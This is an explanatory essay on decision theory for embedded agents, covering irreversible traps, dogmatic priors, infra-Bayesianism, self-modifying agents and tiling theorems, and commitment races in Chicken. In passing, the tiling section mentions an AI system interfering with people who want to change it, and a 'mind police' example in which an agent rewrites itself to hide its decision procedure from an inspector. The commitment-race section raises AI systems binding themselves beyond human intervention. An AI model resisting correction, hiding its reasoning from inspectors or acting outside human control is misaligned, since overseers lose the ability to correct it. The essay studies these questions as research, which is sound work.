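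Suppose the agent opens the left door with probability p and then lives for T steps. It expects pT in the first world and (1 − p)T in the second. These add up to T, so in at least one of the worlds it expects no more than half of what an informed agent would get. After one step inside, it knows which world it is in but can no longer use that knowledge. More computing power would not help. A Bayesian agent that gives the left door a 51 per cent chance of being the good one opens it. That is the best choice by its own prior, but if the prior was misleading, learning cannot undo the mistake.

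### Doing well in the end

A more lenient standard compares the agent with the best that any policy could do from the position the agent has got itself into. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call a policy π strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some class,

V\*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history h gets longer. V^π(h) is the value of continuing with π after h, with later rewards counting for less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V\*(h) is the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. An agent behind the bad door meets this standard perfectly, because no policy would do better in its place.

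Even so, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the standard in every computable environment, provided a program can compute how the agent discounts later rewards. Their proof uses an agent that can go up or down at each step. Suppose each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

1. In the first environment, going up pays 1/2 and going down pays 0, so always going up is worth 0.5. An agent about to go down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36. If it meets the standard, it must at some point stop making such runs for good.
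2. The second environment is identical up to that point. After it, a run of three downs unlocks a prize, and every down from the third onwards pays 1. Always going down is now worth 0.81.
3. The agent never makes the run, so it sees exactly what it would have seen in the first environment. Its value stays at 0.5 or below.

An agent therefore fails in the first environment if it keeps checking for the prize, and in some version of the second if it stops. Lattimore and Hutter also considered a weaker standard, which requires only the average gap to shrink to zero. No computable deterministic policy meets even this standard, because a computable environment can run the policy's program and reward only the action the policy doesn't choose.

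Agents that randomize can avoid the first result. If an agent explores with probability 1/t at step t, exploration becomes so rare that it barely reduces the agent's reward, yet the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built an agent called Inq on this principle. Inq plans exploratory expeditions of every length, and is more likely to take the next step of an expedition when it expects to learn more from that expedition. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, as long as it doesn't become more and more far-sighted with age.

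*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent with this guarantee has to keep trying everything. If it keeps getting opportunities to do something that carries a 1 per cent risk of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent. With probability one, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to. The paper calls the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have the means to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the agent can't keep its reward close to the maximum forever, since an agent that could would have nothing better to look for. An agent can meet this guarantee only because the standard doesn't count falling into a trap as a failure.

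### A prior that experience never corrects

AIXI explores only when its prior makes exploring worthwhile in expected reward. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this to make it follow almost any policy. They pick a computable policy, however poor, and imagine an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Their prior gives this environment a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε is any small positive number, and spreads the remaining ε/(1 + ε) over all environments in the usual way.

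While the agent obeys, the threatening environment makes the same predictions as the rest of the prior, so the weights never change. Departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), because the agent expects to get nothing if the threat is real. With ε at 0.01, the agent is about 99 per cent sure of the threat, and it obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.01. In Leike and Hutter's example, AIXI with this prior sticks to a policy for guessing bits that gets only every third bit right, though tossing a coin would get half of them right.

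This "dogmatic" prior is still universal, since it gives some weight to every environment in Hutter's class, and AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it actually takes. The bias is also small by the usual measure, since setting ε to 0.01 lengthens the description of an ordinary environment by at most 7 bits. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring a prior to stay close to a reference prior only moves the problem to the choice of reference.

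The environments in their proof that every policy is Pareto optimal are also two-door worlds, with the doors placed at a point where two policies choose different actions.

Threats don't work on every agent, however. An agent that cares only about its next reward learns to predict bits under any universal prior, because it gives no weight to a future without rewards. Threats of permanent loss also fail in environments where no loss is permanent.

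### Ways back, restarts and advice

In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) define recoverable environments by comparing two agents. One follows the best policy throughout, and the other follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best. An environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the second agent's prospects after the switch approach the first agent's. In a recoverable environment, Thompson sampling, which acts on hypotheses picked at random, has sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per step relative to the best policy for that environment shrinks to zero.

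An environment can fail to be recoverable even if the agent can undo its mistakes. Suppose an agent needs ten steps to walk out of the wrong room. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, those ten steps make up 65 per cent of the value of its future, however old it is, so the environment isn't recoverable. The agent has to look further ahead as it gets older, so that ten steps come to matter less, but its horizon must grow more slowly than its age. The theorem also gives no rate of learning. In another example from Hutter's paper, one output out of N is correct and the others earn nothing. An agent guessing a six-digit code could therefore fail 999,999 times before it succeeded, even if it could undo everything it did.

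Restarts also solve the two-door problem. If someone takes the agent back to the doors every 100 steps, it loses 100 steps of reward once by choosing wrongly, and then it knows which door to open. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes recoverable errors in one form or another. They object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. In a smaller body of work, errors can be permanent, but the agent is told in advance which actions are catastrophic or is given one policy known to be safe.

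Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask a mentor what he would do in its situation. The agent asks when its situation isn't similar to any it has met before, and in the two-door world it would ask once. It starts with no knowledge of its environment, never restarts and may never see the same situation twice. They prove that its total loss compared with the mentor and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient.

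The proof requires that what the mentor does in one situation be a good guide to similar situations, and that the agent have a measure of similarity. It also pays heavily for complexity. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on total loss after T steps grows as

T^((2n + 1) / (2n + 2))

Ignoring constants, this allows an average loss of about 0.03 per step over a million steps when n is 1, but 0.53 when n is 10.

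These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, who may be mediocre. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, showed in 2019 that the agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor never takes an unsafe action and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues report that her proof assumes finitely many situations and hypotheses. In each case, the agent is safe because someone else already knows what is dangerous.

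### Hypotheses about part of the world

A mentor can warn an agent about traps, but the agent's hypotheses still have to fit inside it, so they can't describe the whole world. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents in this position. Kosoy explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021) with an endless sequence of bits. Suppose every second bit is zero and the others follow no rule that the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis must give probabilities for all the bits, so every hypothesis the agent can hold is wrong about the other bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can include all distributions in which every second bit is zero and make no prediction about the rest.

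The set has to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. For a single event, this gives a range of probabilities. The agent rates each act by its expected value under the least favourable member of the set and chooses the highest-rated act. Suppose its probability of rain ranges from 0.3 to 0.45. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 whatever the weather, while leaving it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving the umbrella is worth 5.5 in the worst case, so the agent takes it. A Bayesian using the midpoint, 0.375, would value leaving the umbrella at 6.25 and so would leave it.

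The agent has an ordinary prior over these sets and learns which of them fit. If the world has one of the properties the agent considers, the agent can learn and exploit it, even if it never understands anything else about the world. This weakens the grain of truth condition. The agent's prior must still include some true and useful partial description of the world, but no longer needs a complete one.

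Traps remain as bad as before. If the agent puts both two-door worlds into one set, neither door guarantees it any reward. Tossing a coin to choose a door guarantees it half the reward in expectation, the most any policy can guarantee.

Updating a set of probability distributions is harder than updating one. Kosoy explained that simply conditioning every distribution in the set makes the agent dynamically inconsistent. Infra-Bayesian updating therefore gives each distribution a number, equal to the value the agent's policy would have earned in the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. This number can change which distribution is the least favourable, and so what the agent should do. A Bayesian can ignore it because, with only one distribution, it adds the same amount to the value of every remaining act.

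### Predictors as a source of contradictions

Kosoy regards predictors as a special case of a world too large to model, since an agent can't fully model something that predicts it. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows how the theory handles them. The agent assigns no probabilities to the predictions that a perfect predictor might have made, and considers the worst of them. If it then does something that contradicts the prediction, that course of events stops and counts as having no loss at all. In Newcomb's problem, with a loss of 0 for getting the million and 1 for getting only 1,000 dollars, the losses are:

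| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | 0 | 0 (contradiction) |
| Take both boxes | 0 (contradiction) | 1 |

The worst-case loss is 0 for taking one box and 1 for taking both, so the infra-Bayesian agent takes one. An EDT agent that assigned zero probability to wrong predictions would do the same. The two theories recommend different actions in counterfactual mugging. With the sums used earlier, let the loss be 0 for winning 100 dollars, 1 for paying 10 dollars, and 100/110, or about 0.91, for ending up with nothing. A policy of paying has a worst-case loss of 0.5 and a policy of refusing has one of 0.91, so the infra-Bayesian agent pays. In XOR Blackmail, it refuses to pay, while an EDT agent pays.

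The method relies on the agent having a chance to disprove a wrong prediction. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills box B only if she expects the agent to take B alone on seeing it full. The agent would do best to adopt that policy. But in the worst case she expects it to take both boxes, so she leaves B empty. The agent never sees B full, so it cannot disprove her prediction, and it gets at most 1,000 dollars. An agent that takes both boxes on seeing B full also gets 1,000 dollars in its worst case, so the rule does not favor the better policy.

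*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025), the sequence of posts to which this treatment belongs, calls the condition that rules out such cases pseudocausality. Roughly, a policy that visibly matches the best policy in every situation it actually meets must do just as well. A little noise can restore the condition. Suppose the predictor fills the box 5 per cent of the time whatever she expects, and the game repeats. Each round of wrong prediction then has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a contradiction, and a run of 100 such rounds has only a 0.6 per cent chance of avoiding one. The worst case therefore cannot include a predictor who is wrong for long, and the agent's average result approaches the best possible. This requires a game that repeats, a predictor whose errors would eventually show, and a prior that includes a hypothesis of this kind.

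Gelb's sequence has largely replaced the original presentation from 2020. A note on Diffractor's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* now warns that its notation is obsolete and recommends Gelb's version. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first working agent. The agent stores only the corners of each set, since the least favourable member can always be found among them. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners in an environment with uncertainty of this kind, and it took one box in Newcomb's problem. So far it handles only problems that have finitely many outcomes and in which the agent's situation doesn't change from one choice to the next. The second restriction excludes traps, because a trap is a lasting change of situation.

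### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and can't work out every consequence of what it knows. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward, rather than describing the world. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict.

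Suppose the agent usually earns 5, and a hypothesis promises 7 for some other option. If each test earns 3, the hypothesis falls another 4 short every time, and the agent may go on rejecting it. If the tests earn 7, the agent can't keep settling for 5. The idea resembles logical induction, with promises in place of trades, but the agent loses actual reward when a test fails, while a trader in a logical inductor's market can lose only its own imaginary money. For this testing to work, the agent has to face similar decisions repeatedly, and no test may ruin the later ones. Once the agent has gone through the bad door, every hypothesis that promises a reward fails, including the one that recommended the other door.

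In Newcomb's problem, the criterion's implications depend on whether the predictor foresees the agent's tests. If she does, every test of taking one box yields $1,000,000 and every test of taking both yields $1,000. The hypothesis that recommends one box and promises $1,000,000 is therefore right in every test, so the agent comes to take one box almost every time. If the predictor foresees only the agent's usual behaviour, the agent can't settle on taking one box. If it did, an unexpected test of taking both would yield $1,001,000, and a hypothesis that promised this amount would be right whenever the agent tested it. The agent can settle on taking both, because an unexpected test of taking one box would then yield nothing.

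When such agents face each other, each is part of the environment in which the other runs its tests. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. Folk theorems, familiar from the study of repeated games, show that a wide range of outcomes can be stable, usually including both cooperation and its breakdown. The criterion therefore does not determine how two of these agents will end up treating each other.

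## Agents that can rewrite themselves

The agents in the last section learn which options are good, but they never change their procedure for choosing. A program that can edit its own code could replace that procedure. This suggests testing a decision theory by giving an agent that follows it the chance to switch to another theory, and seeing whether the agent chooses to. Demski and colleagues hold that a theory that recommends switching is in some sense inconsistent.

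In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it would not modify that self given the chance. A property tiles if each stage of the agent trusts the next to keep it, so that the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. The same question arises between different agents, for instance when people ask whether they would have reason to change an AI system they built, or when the system could interfere with people who want to change it.

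This test is stricter than dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent in Omega's coin game never departs from its plan, because it plans only what it expects to do. But before the toss it would spend a dollar on a contract that forces it to pay Omega, and it can bind itself in the same way for free by rewriting its own code.

### How far a CDT agent would go

Suppose a CDT agent learns that it will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and it can rewrite itself now. If the predictor is going to read its code tonight, the new code will affect the prediction. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, a program that takes one box has a far higher expected payoff than a program that takes both, so the CDT agent rewrites itself to take one box.

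If the predictor read the code this morning, nothing the agent writes now can change what is in the boxes. The agent therefore calculates that a program that takes both boxes will earn $1,000 more than one that takes a single box, whatever the boxes contain. So the best program by CDT's standards takes one box if the prediction was based on code written after seven o'clock, and both boxes otherwise. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a wiki entry named after this program, adds that the program takes both boxes even if the predictor studied the original agent and worked out what it would turn into.

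A CDT agent has a motive to write in this exception, even though a plain one-boxer would find the box full if the predictor had foreseen the rewriting. Leaving the exception out for that reason would mean treating the choice of program as evidence about an earlier prediction, and a CDT agent ignores such evidence when it chooses a program, just as it does when it chooses boxes.

Any programs that Son of CDT writes keep seven o'clock as their dividing line. In a prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate with copies made at eight but defect against copies made at six. Son of CDT has no reason to change itself again, so it passes the test that CDT failed. But a different CDT agent that gained the ability to rewrite itself a day later would draw the line a day later, and the two would respond differently to a prediction made in between. Stability therefore doesn't pick out a single theory, because what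 a stable agent does can depend on an accident of its history.

### Theories that recommend themselves

Philosophers have a version of this test that doesn't involve code, which Brian Skyrms discussed in 1982 and Meacham discussed in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a decision theory self-undermining if, by its own standards, using it is impermissible. He argues that no such theory can be correct. If one were, it would be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all right, which seems absurd. It could still make sense to avoid a correct theory that was too hard to compute. Pettigrew excludes this possibility by considering ideal agents, but a theory for embedded agents has to allow for it.

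Pettigrew imagines an agent that will face a choice between two options but doesn't yet know their utilities. It must decide now which decision theory to use, and the utility of each theory is the utility of the option it selects. He proves that expected utility theory recommends itself, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the choices it might face. For each possible choice, no other theory has a higher expected utility by the agent's own probabilities, so no other theory can have a higher average over all of them.

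Many rivals fail. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, for example, counts an option's worst outcome in full and multiplies each further gain by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose the function squares the chance. An 80 per cent chance of 1.5 is then worth 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the agent prefers a sure 1. Now suppose it is equally likely to face this choice or simply to be given 2, and doesn't know which. Its two possible plans are worth

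take the sure 1: 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25

take the gamble: 0.81 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.34

Judged in advance, the agent would do better to use expected utility theory, which takes the gamble. Pettigrew tried fifteen powers between 0.5 and 2, including the square, and none of these versions recommended itself when every choice was equally likely.

Most rules for agents with ranges of probabilities also fail for at least some ranges. One of these rules picks the act with the best worst-case expected value, as infra-Bayesian agents do. But Pettigrew's result may not apply to infra-Bayesian agents, because when they update, they take account of what their policy would have earned in other circumstances, while the agents he considers judge each choice separately.

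Passing the test proves little, because a theory that permits every choice also permits choosing itself. Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst outcome, passes too. Under any rule, the agent might face a choice in which both options pay the lowest possible amount, so every rule has the same worst outcome and maximin permits them all.

Pettigrew's theorem also assumes that the agent's options don't affect which state of the world the agent is in, and that the choices it will face don't depend on which theory it adopts. Both assumptions can fail when the agent faces a predictor. Pettigrew leaves open whether CDT and EDT recommend themselves in his sense.

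### Agents that act only on proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began the study of tiling in 2013 with agents that act only after proving that the action will achieve their goal. Such an agent may want to build a successor without working out everything the successor will do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the first agent must therefore endorse in advance every judgement the successor might make.

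If the successor uses the same formal system, the first agent needs to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every claim P on which the successor might act. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for claims it can already prove. The first agent therefore cannot give such a successor general permission to act on what it proves. The Alignment Forum's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. One way around it is to let the second agent prove theorems but never act, which makes it an assistant instead of a successor.

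Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not prove that any probabilistic agent tiles. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* sketches a proof of tiling for agents that maximize expected utility and update on what they learn. In one example, an agent is rewarded for performing the "hamster dance" but only half remembers the steps, which another program knows. If the agent can compute the program's next move, it can copy that move and keep its own way of choosing. Otherwise, it does better by turning itself into the program, even though the environment rewards only the dance.

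The proof also fails if the agent sometimes explores at random. Yet without exploration, its beliefs about actions it never takes may become nonsense, as they did for Demski and Garrabrant's agent that feared cosmic rays.

### The first theorem in *Understanding Trust*

Demski and colleagues begin with UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. Some of the agent's actions modify the agent itself, forcing it to respond in particular ways in particular situations. Each of these actions has a matching pretence that looks the same from outside. For example, if the action is to rewire a circuit with a soldering iron, the pretence is to wave the iron about convincingly.

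Any policy π then has an effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. It replaces each self-modifying action with pretending to take that action, and it includes the responses that the modification would have forced. Suppose an agent hears of Omega's coin game before the toss. One policy is "rewire myself to pay, and refuse on heads", where the rewiring overrides the refusal. Its effective policy is "pretend to rewire myself, and pay on heads". Both are worth 45 dollars if Omega's payout depends only on whether the agent would pay.

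The theorem needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which states that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The proof is short:

1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification.
2. eff(π) contains no self-modification, so there is nothing left to remove from it, and eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy. By Policy Fairness, Eₚ(u | π\* = π) = Eₚ(u | π\* = eff(π)).
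4. Every self-modifying policy is therefore matched by an equally good policy without self-modification, and UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The agent may still be indifferent, and might then rewrite itself into something that behaves in the same way.

The proof computes every expected value from the agent's prior, so the theorem gives no protection against a bad prior. An agent that expects to live in Lizard World, where lizards reward those who act on updated beliefs, may have reason to become updateful. But if it chooses updateful behaviour as its policy from the start, it gains nothing by rewriting itself. An agent whose prior makes it pay Omega for fifty years also expects no gain from rewriting itself. Demski's Eventual Learning, which would end the payments, fails the test because the agent's original prior favours paying forever.

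### Punishing a way of thinking

Policy Fairness is the idea that an environment should treat agents according to what they do. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. Newcomb's predictor is fair in this sense if she responds only to how many boxes the agent would take.

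*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an unfair environment in which a "mind police" destroys any agent it judges to be using a particular decision theory, such as UDT 1.1. Before the police arrive, a UDT 1.1 agent could replace its calculations with a fixed table of the same responses. It would then survive without changing its behavior, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. Because one can invent such a police force for any decision theory, Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption.

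The mind police example is far-fetched, but less dramatic violations of Policy Fairness are common for embedded agents, because their thinking is a physical process. A battery-powered robot saves power if it replaces its calculations with a table of their answers. Other agents may be able to check a simple circuit but not follow a long calculation. They will then rely on a promise the robot has wired in, but not on one it would have kept anyway after thinking it over. Alex Appel's UDT1.01 includes a separate term for opponents of this kind. Policy Fairness excludes both cases, so in the real world even an updateless agent could have ordinary reasons to change its code.

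### Choosing one response at a time

The first theorem involves little trust, because an agent using UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single calculation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed the Vingean Principle, that a tiling result should allow for an agent that can't predict what its later self will do. UDT 1.0 fits this principle better, because an agent using it chooses each response separately and is uncertain about the others.

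But UDT 1.0 may want to rewrite itself when its responses need to be coordinated. In the button game, pressing green in both rounds pays $10, pressing red in both pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. Suppose the agent is sure that it will press red in the second round. Then pressing red in the first round is worth $5 to it, and pressing green is worth nothing. If it could rewire itself to press green in the second round, it would do so and press green in the first round too, because that would be worth $10.

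The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good as the agent's actual one, then each response in that policy, considered separately, also seems to the agent at least as good as its actual response. The button game violates this because two greens are better than two reds, but a single green looks worse than a single red.

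If Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By fairness, the agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one. By coordination, the effective policy's response in any situation, which involves no self-modification, then seems at least as good as the actual response. So no self-modifying action can be strictly better than all the others. Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this theorem too, because the agent trusts itself on the basis of what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

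### The third theorem

In the third theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. For example, a chess program choosing a move could also rewrite itself now to give a certain reply in a position that may come up later. The theorem makes five assumptions.

| Assumption | What it requires of the chess program |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each rewiring fixes one reply in one other position, and that reply is an ordinary move |
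| Fine-Grained Fairness | Moving and fixing a reply is worth the same as moving and pretending to fix it, given that the program would make that reply anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | The program expects to do at least as well by later making "whatever reply belongs to the best combination of move and reply" as with the best combination it could name |
| Action Coordination | The program is certain that the reply its rule rates highest separately also belongs to the best combination |
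| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The program is certain that it will make whichever reply its rule rates highest, though it need not know which |

The argument begins with the value of making some move and fixing some reply, and shows that an ordinary move is at least as good:

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this value equals that of making the move and only pretending to fix the reply, given that the program will make that reply anyway.
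2. That can't exceed the value of the best combination of an ordinary move now and a reply later.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best combination is worth no more than the best move now, given that the program will later make whatever reply belongs to the best combination.
4. By Action Coordination, that is the reply its rule would select separately. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the program already knows that it will follow its rule. The condition therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best ordinary move.

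Limited Self-Modification ensures that a rewiring never sets off further rewirings, so the argument has to cover only two positions at a time. The program never has to know which reply it will make, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean Principle, at least formally.

### Knowing how good a move will be

Faith in Joint Argmax is the most demanding assumption. Suppose the program has two possible replies in the later position, and estimates a 70 per cent chance of winning with the first and 60 per cent with the second. Its rule will select the first, but the program hasn't yet worked this out and considers either selection equally likely. It therefore estimates a 65 per cent chance of winning if it leaves the choice to its rule, and 70 per cent if it fixes the first reply now. So it rewires itself, although its rule would have made the same reply.

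To satisfy the assumption, the program must value the unknown reply at 70 per cent or more. Demski and colleagues admit that this is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and they call it almost a violation of the Vingean Principle. An agent with unlimited computing power would avoid this difficulty because it would already know what its rule selects.

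The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and others have a framework that allows this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it.

### Agents with limited computation

Demski and colleagues conjecture that an agent based on Bayesian logical induction could do without some of this idealization if its beliefs met further conditions. For example, its expectation for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of its expectations for each, even when the sentences describing them are too long for the market to price. It should also follow Soto's rule that belief in a general claim should extend to its instances. The researchers hope that some version of these conditions would yield a tiling theorem that is more realistic, "if still woefully unrealistic".

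They have not proved this, but there has been some progress since. The theorems above treat self-modification as a special class of action that always works. In *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, Demski reports that in a second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), the agent instead assigns every action some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. Demski's page at MATS, a research mentoring programme, describes a further project on updateful agents. The project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and studies when the first should trust the second.

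*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses the chess problem. It allows the agent to undervalue its future choice by some amount, such as the 5 percentage points above, and proves that the agent then never prefers a self-modifying action by more than that amount. If the agent repeatedly tests its options, as Oesterheld and colleagues' bounded agents do, the average error shrinks to zero.

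The result still needs an assumption about how the agent's responses in different situations are related. Suppose act A is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does in another situation, and act B is worth 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent responds worse in the other situation when it takes A, and better when it takes B, then A is worth 0.2 and B 0.8. Newcomb's problem has the same structure. The basic version of the theorem excludes such links by assuming that what the agent does in one situation is no evidence about what it does in the other.

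An agent can do without this assumption if it accepts a policy that may not be the best overall, or if it commits to exploring. But exploration brings back the danger of traps, and a rewrite can itself be a trap. Demski and colleagues expect that any realistic theorem about learning agents will have to restrict permanent self-modification, because an agent can never observe all of its consequences.

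## The game of Chicken and the race to commit first

An agent that can rewrite its own code can make threats and promises that it would otherwise fail to keep. When several agents can do this, each has to consider what the others may already have committed to. The standard example is Chicken, the game between two drivers that Alice played earlier against a predictor. This time she and Bob have the same abilities, and the payoffs are as follows, with hers first:

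| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Alice goes straight | 4, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose each driver has to commit without seeing what the other does. If Alice thinks Bob will swerve with probability q, her options are worth

EU(straight) = 4q − 10(1 − q) = 14q − 10

EU(swerve) = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

Going straight is better only if q is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. If each driver is 95 per cent sure that the other will swerve, each expects 3.3 from going straight and 2.9 from swerving. Both therefore commit to going straight and they crash, though neither has miscalculated. Talking beforehand might not have helped, because an agreement to swerve would give each of them only 3, less than the 3.3 each expects without it.

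Chicken has three Nash equilibria, so the drivers can't work out from game theory alone what to expect of each other. In two of the equilibria, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. Each then gets an average payoff of 2.83, and they crash in one game out of 144.

### Committing before thinking

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, his best response is to swerve, so she gets 4. If he throws his out first, she gets 1. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do.

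"Before" here refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. If Alice works out that Bob will go straight whatever she does, she swerves, even if he hasn't yet got into his car. Just thinking about him can therefore weaken her position.

Suppose Bob can foresee whether Alice will investigate his plans before she commits. If she will, he commits to going straight, and she gets 1. If she commits to going straight without investigating, he swerves, unless he has already committed just as blindly. If she gives that a probability of b, committing blindly is worth

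4(1 − b) − 10b = 4 − 14b

This is more than 1 if b is below 3/14, or about 21 per cent. If Bob reasons about her in the same way, both commit blindly and crash. They would do better if both took longer to think, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the other.

Kokotajlo worries that AI systems will commit too early for this reason, while they still know little about each other or about bargaining. People are partly protected because they find it hard to bind themselves and usually have a reputation to protect, whereas an AI system might be able to bind itself just by changing its code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI system's commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand such decisions over to AI.

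### Moving first in every game

Abram Demski describes a UDT agent as trying to move first in every game, or at least to keep the option of doing so. It chooses its policy without first learning what the other player will do, so an updateful opponent has to respond to that policy. In Chicken, a UDT agent can commit to going straight, and an updateful opponent will swerve. The UDT agent can also refuse to give in to threats, which leaves the opponent no reason to make them.

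This advantage disappears when two UDT agents meet. Each chooses its policy without seeing the other's, as if both were choosing at the same moment. Demski compares them to two ordinary agents choosing actions at the last minute. The UDT agents face the same coordination problem but have far more options to consider and less time to think. They have also set aside any experience of how others tend to behave, which an ordinary agent could use.

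Updatelessness helps an agent coordinate with itself because all its possible later selves start from one prior, but two agents may not share a prior. People's beliefs often agree because they have long been learning about the same world, and agents that set aside what they have learned lose this source of agreement. Demski suspects that agents can settle on an equilibrium only by learning about each other, at least through reasoning. He still thinks it wise to be updateless about observations, though he is uncomfortable treating observation and reasoning so differently.

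### Yudkowsky and Soto on information

Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent does not need to avoid information. In Chicken, this means Alice can learn that Bob has thrown away his steering wheel and still go straight, if she would have chosen that policy in advance. Information could harm her only if someone punished her for having it, and Yudkowsky thinks anyone who did so would end up worse off.

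Soto asks whether Alice should let her choice depend on what she finds out about Bob. If she swerves whenever she finds that he has committed to going straight, she never crashes into a driver who would have gone straight anyway, but she gives other drivers a reason to commit. If she goes straight regardless, she gives them no such reason, but she crashes into any driver who does the same.

In the earlier example, Alice should ignore Bob's commitment if she puts b at 10 per cent and respond to it if she puts b at 30 per cent. This illustrates Soto's claim that no rule can settle whether to respond to a commitment independently of an agent's beliefs. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt incompatible policies. Agents who share a prior can fail too, since two drivers who both put b at 10 per cent will crash.

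Soto takes Yudkowsky to believe that superintelligent agents would be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. He replies that some tasks don't get easier as an agent becomes more capable. A strong enough program can always beat a human at Go, but becoming stronger doesn't make it easier for the program to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

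Soto thinks it very likely that nearly all thinking is safe in practice, but only because of the values and habits of mind that agents happen to have. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks common arguments for this are made with too much confidence.

### Shared notions of fairness

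Yudkowsky argues that an agent in a commitment race shouldn't always give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents can divide 10 dollars, and one of them commits to taking 6 or leaving both with nothing. The other considers 5 fair, so it accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 dollars on average, so the first agent gains nothing by making it, however early it commits.

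The same method works in Chicken if both drivers consider it fair for both to swerve. When Alice faces a driver who has committed to going straight, she swerves with a probability slightly below 13/14. He then gets slightly less than

13/14 × 4 + 1/14 × (−10) = 3

which is what he would have got by swerving. But if he goes straight anyway, Alice averages only about 0.21, compared with 1 if she always gave in. Her policy pays off only if enough drivers take it into account. Among drivers who would go straight against someone who always gives in, more than 28 per cent must be willing to swerve once they foresee her policy. A policy of never giving in would need 79 per cent.

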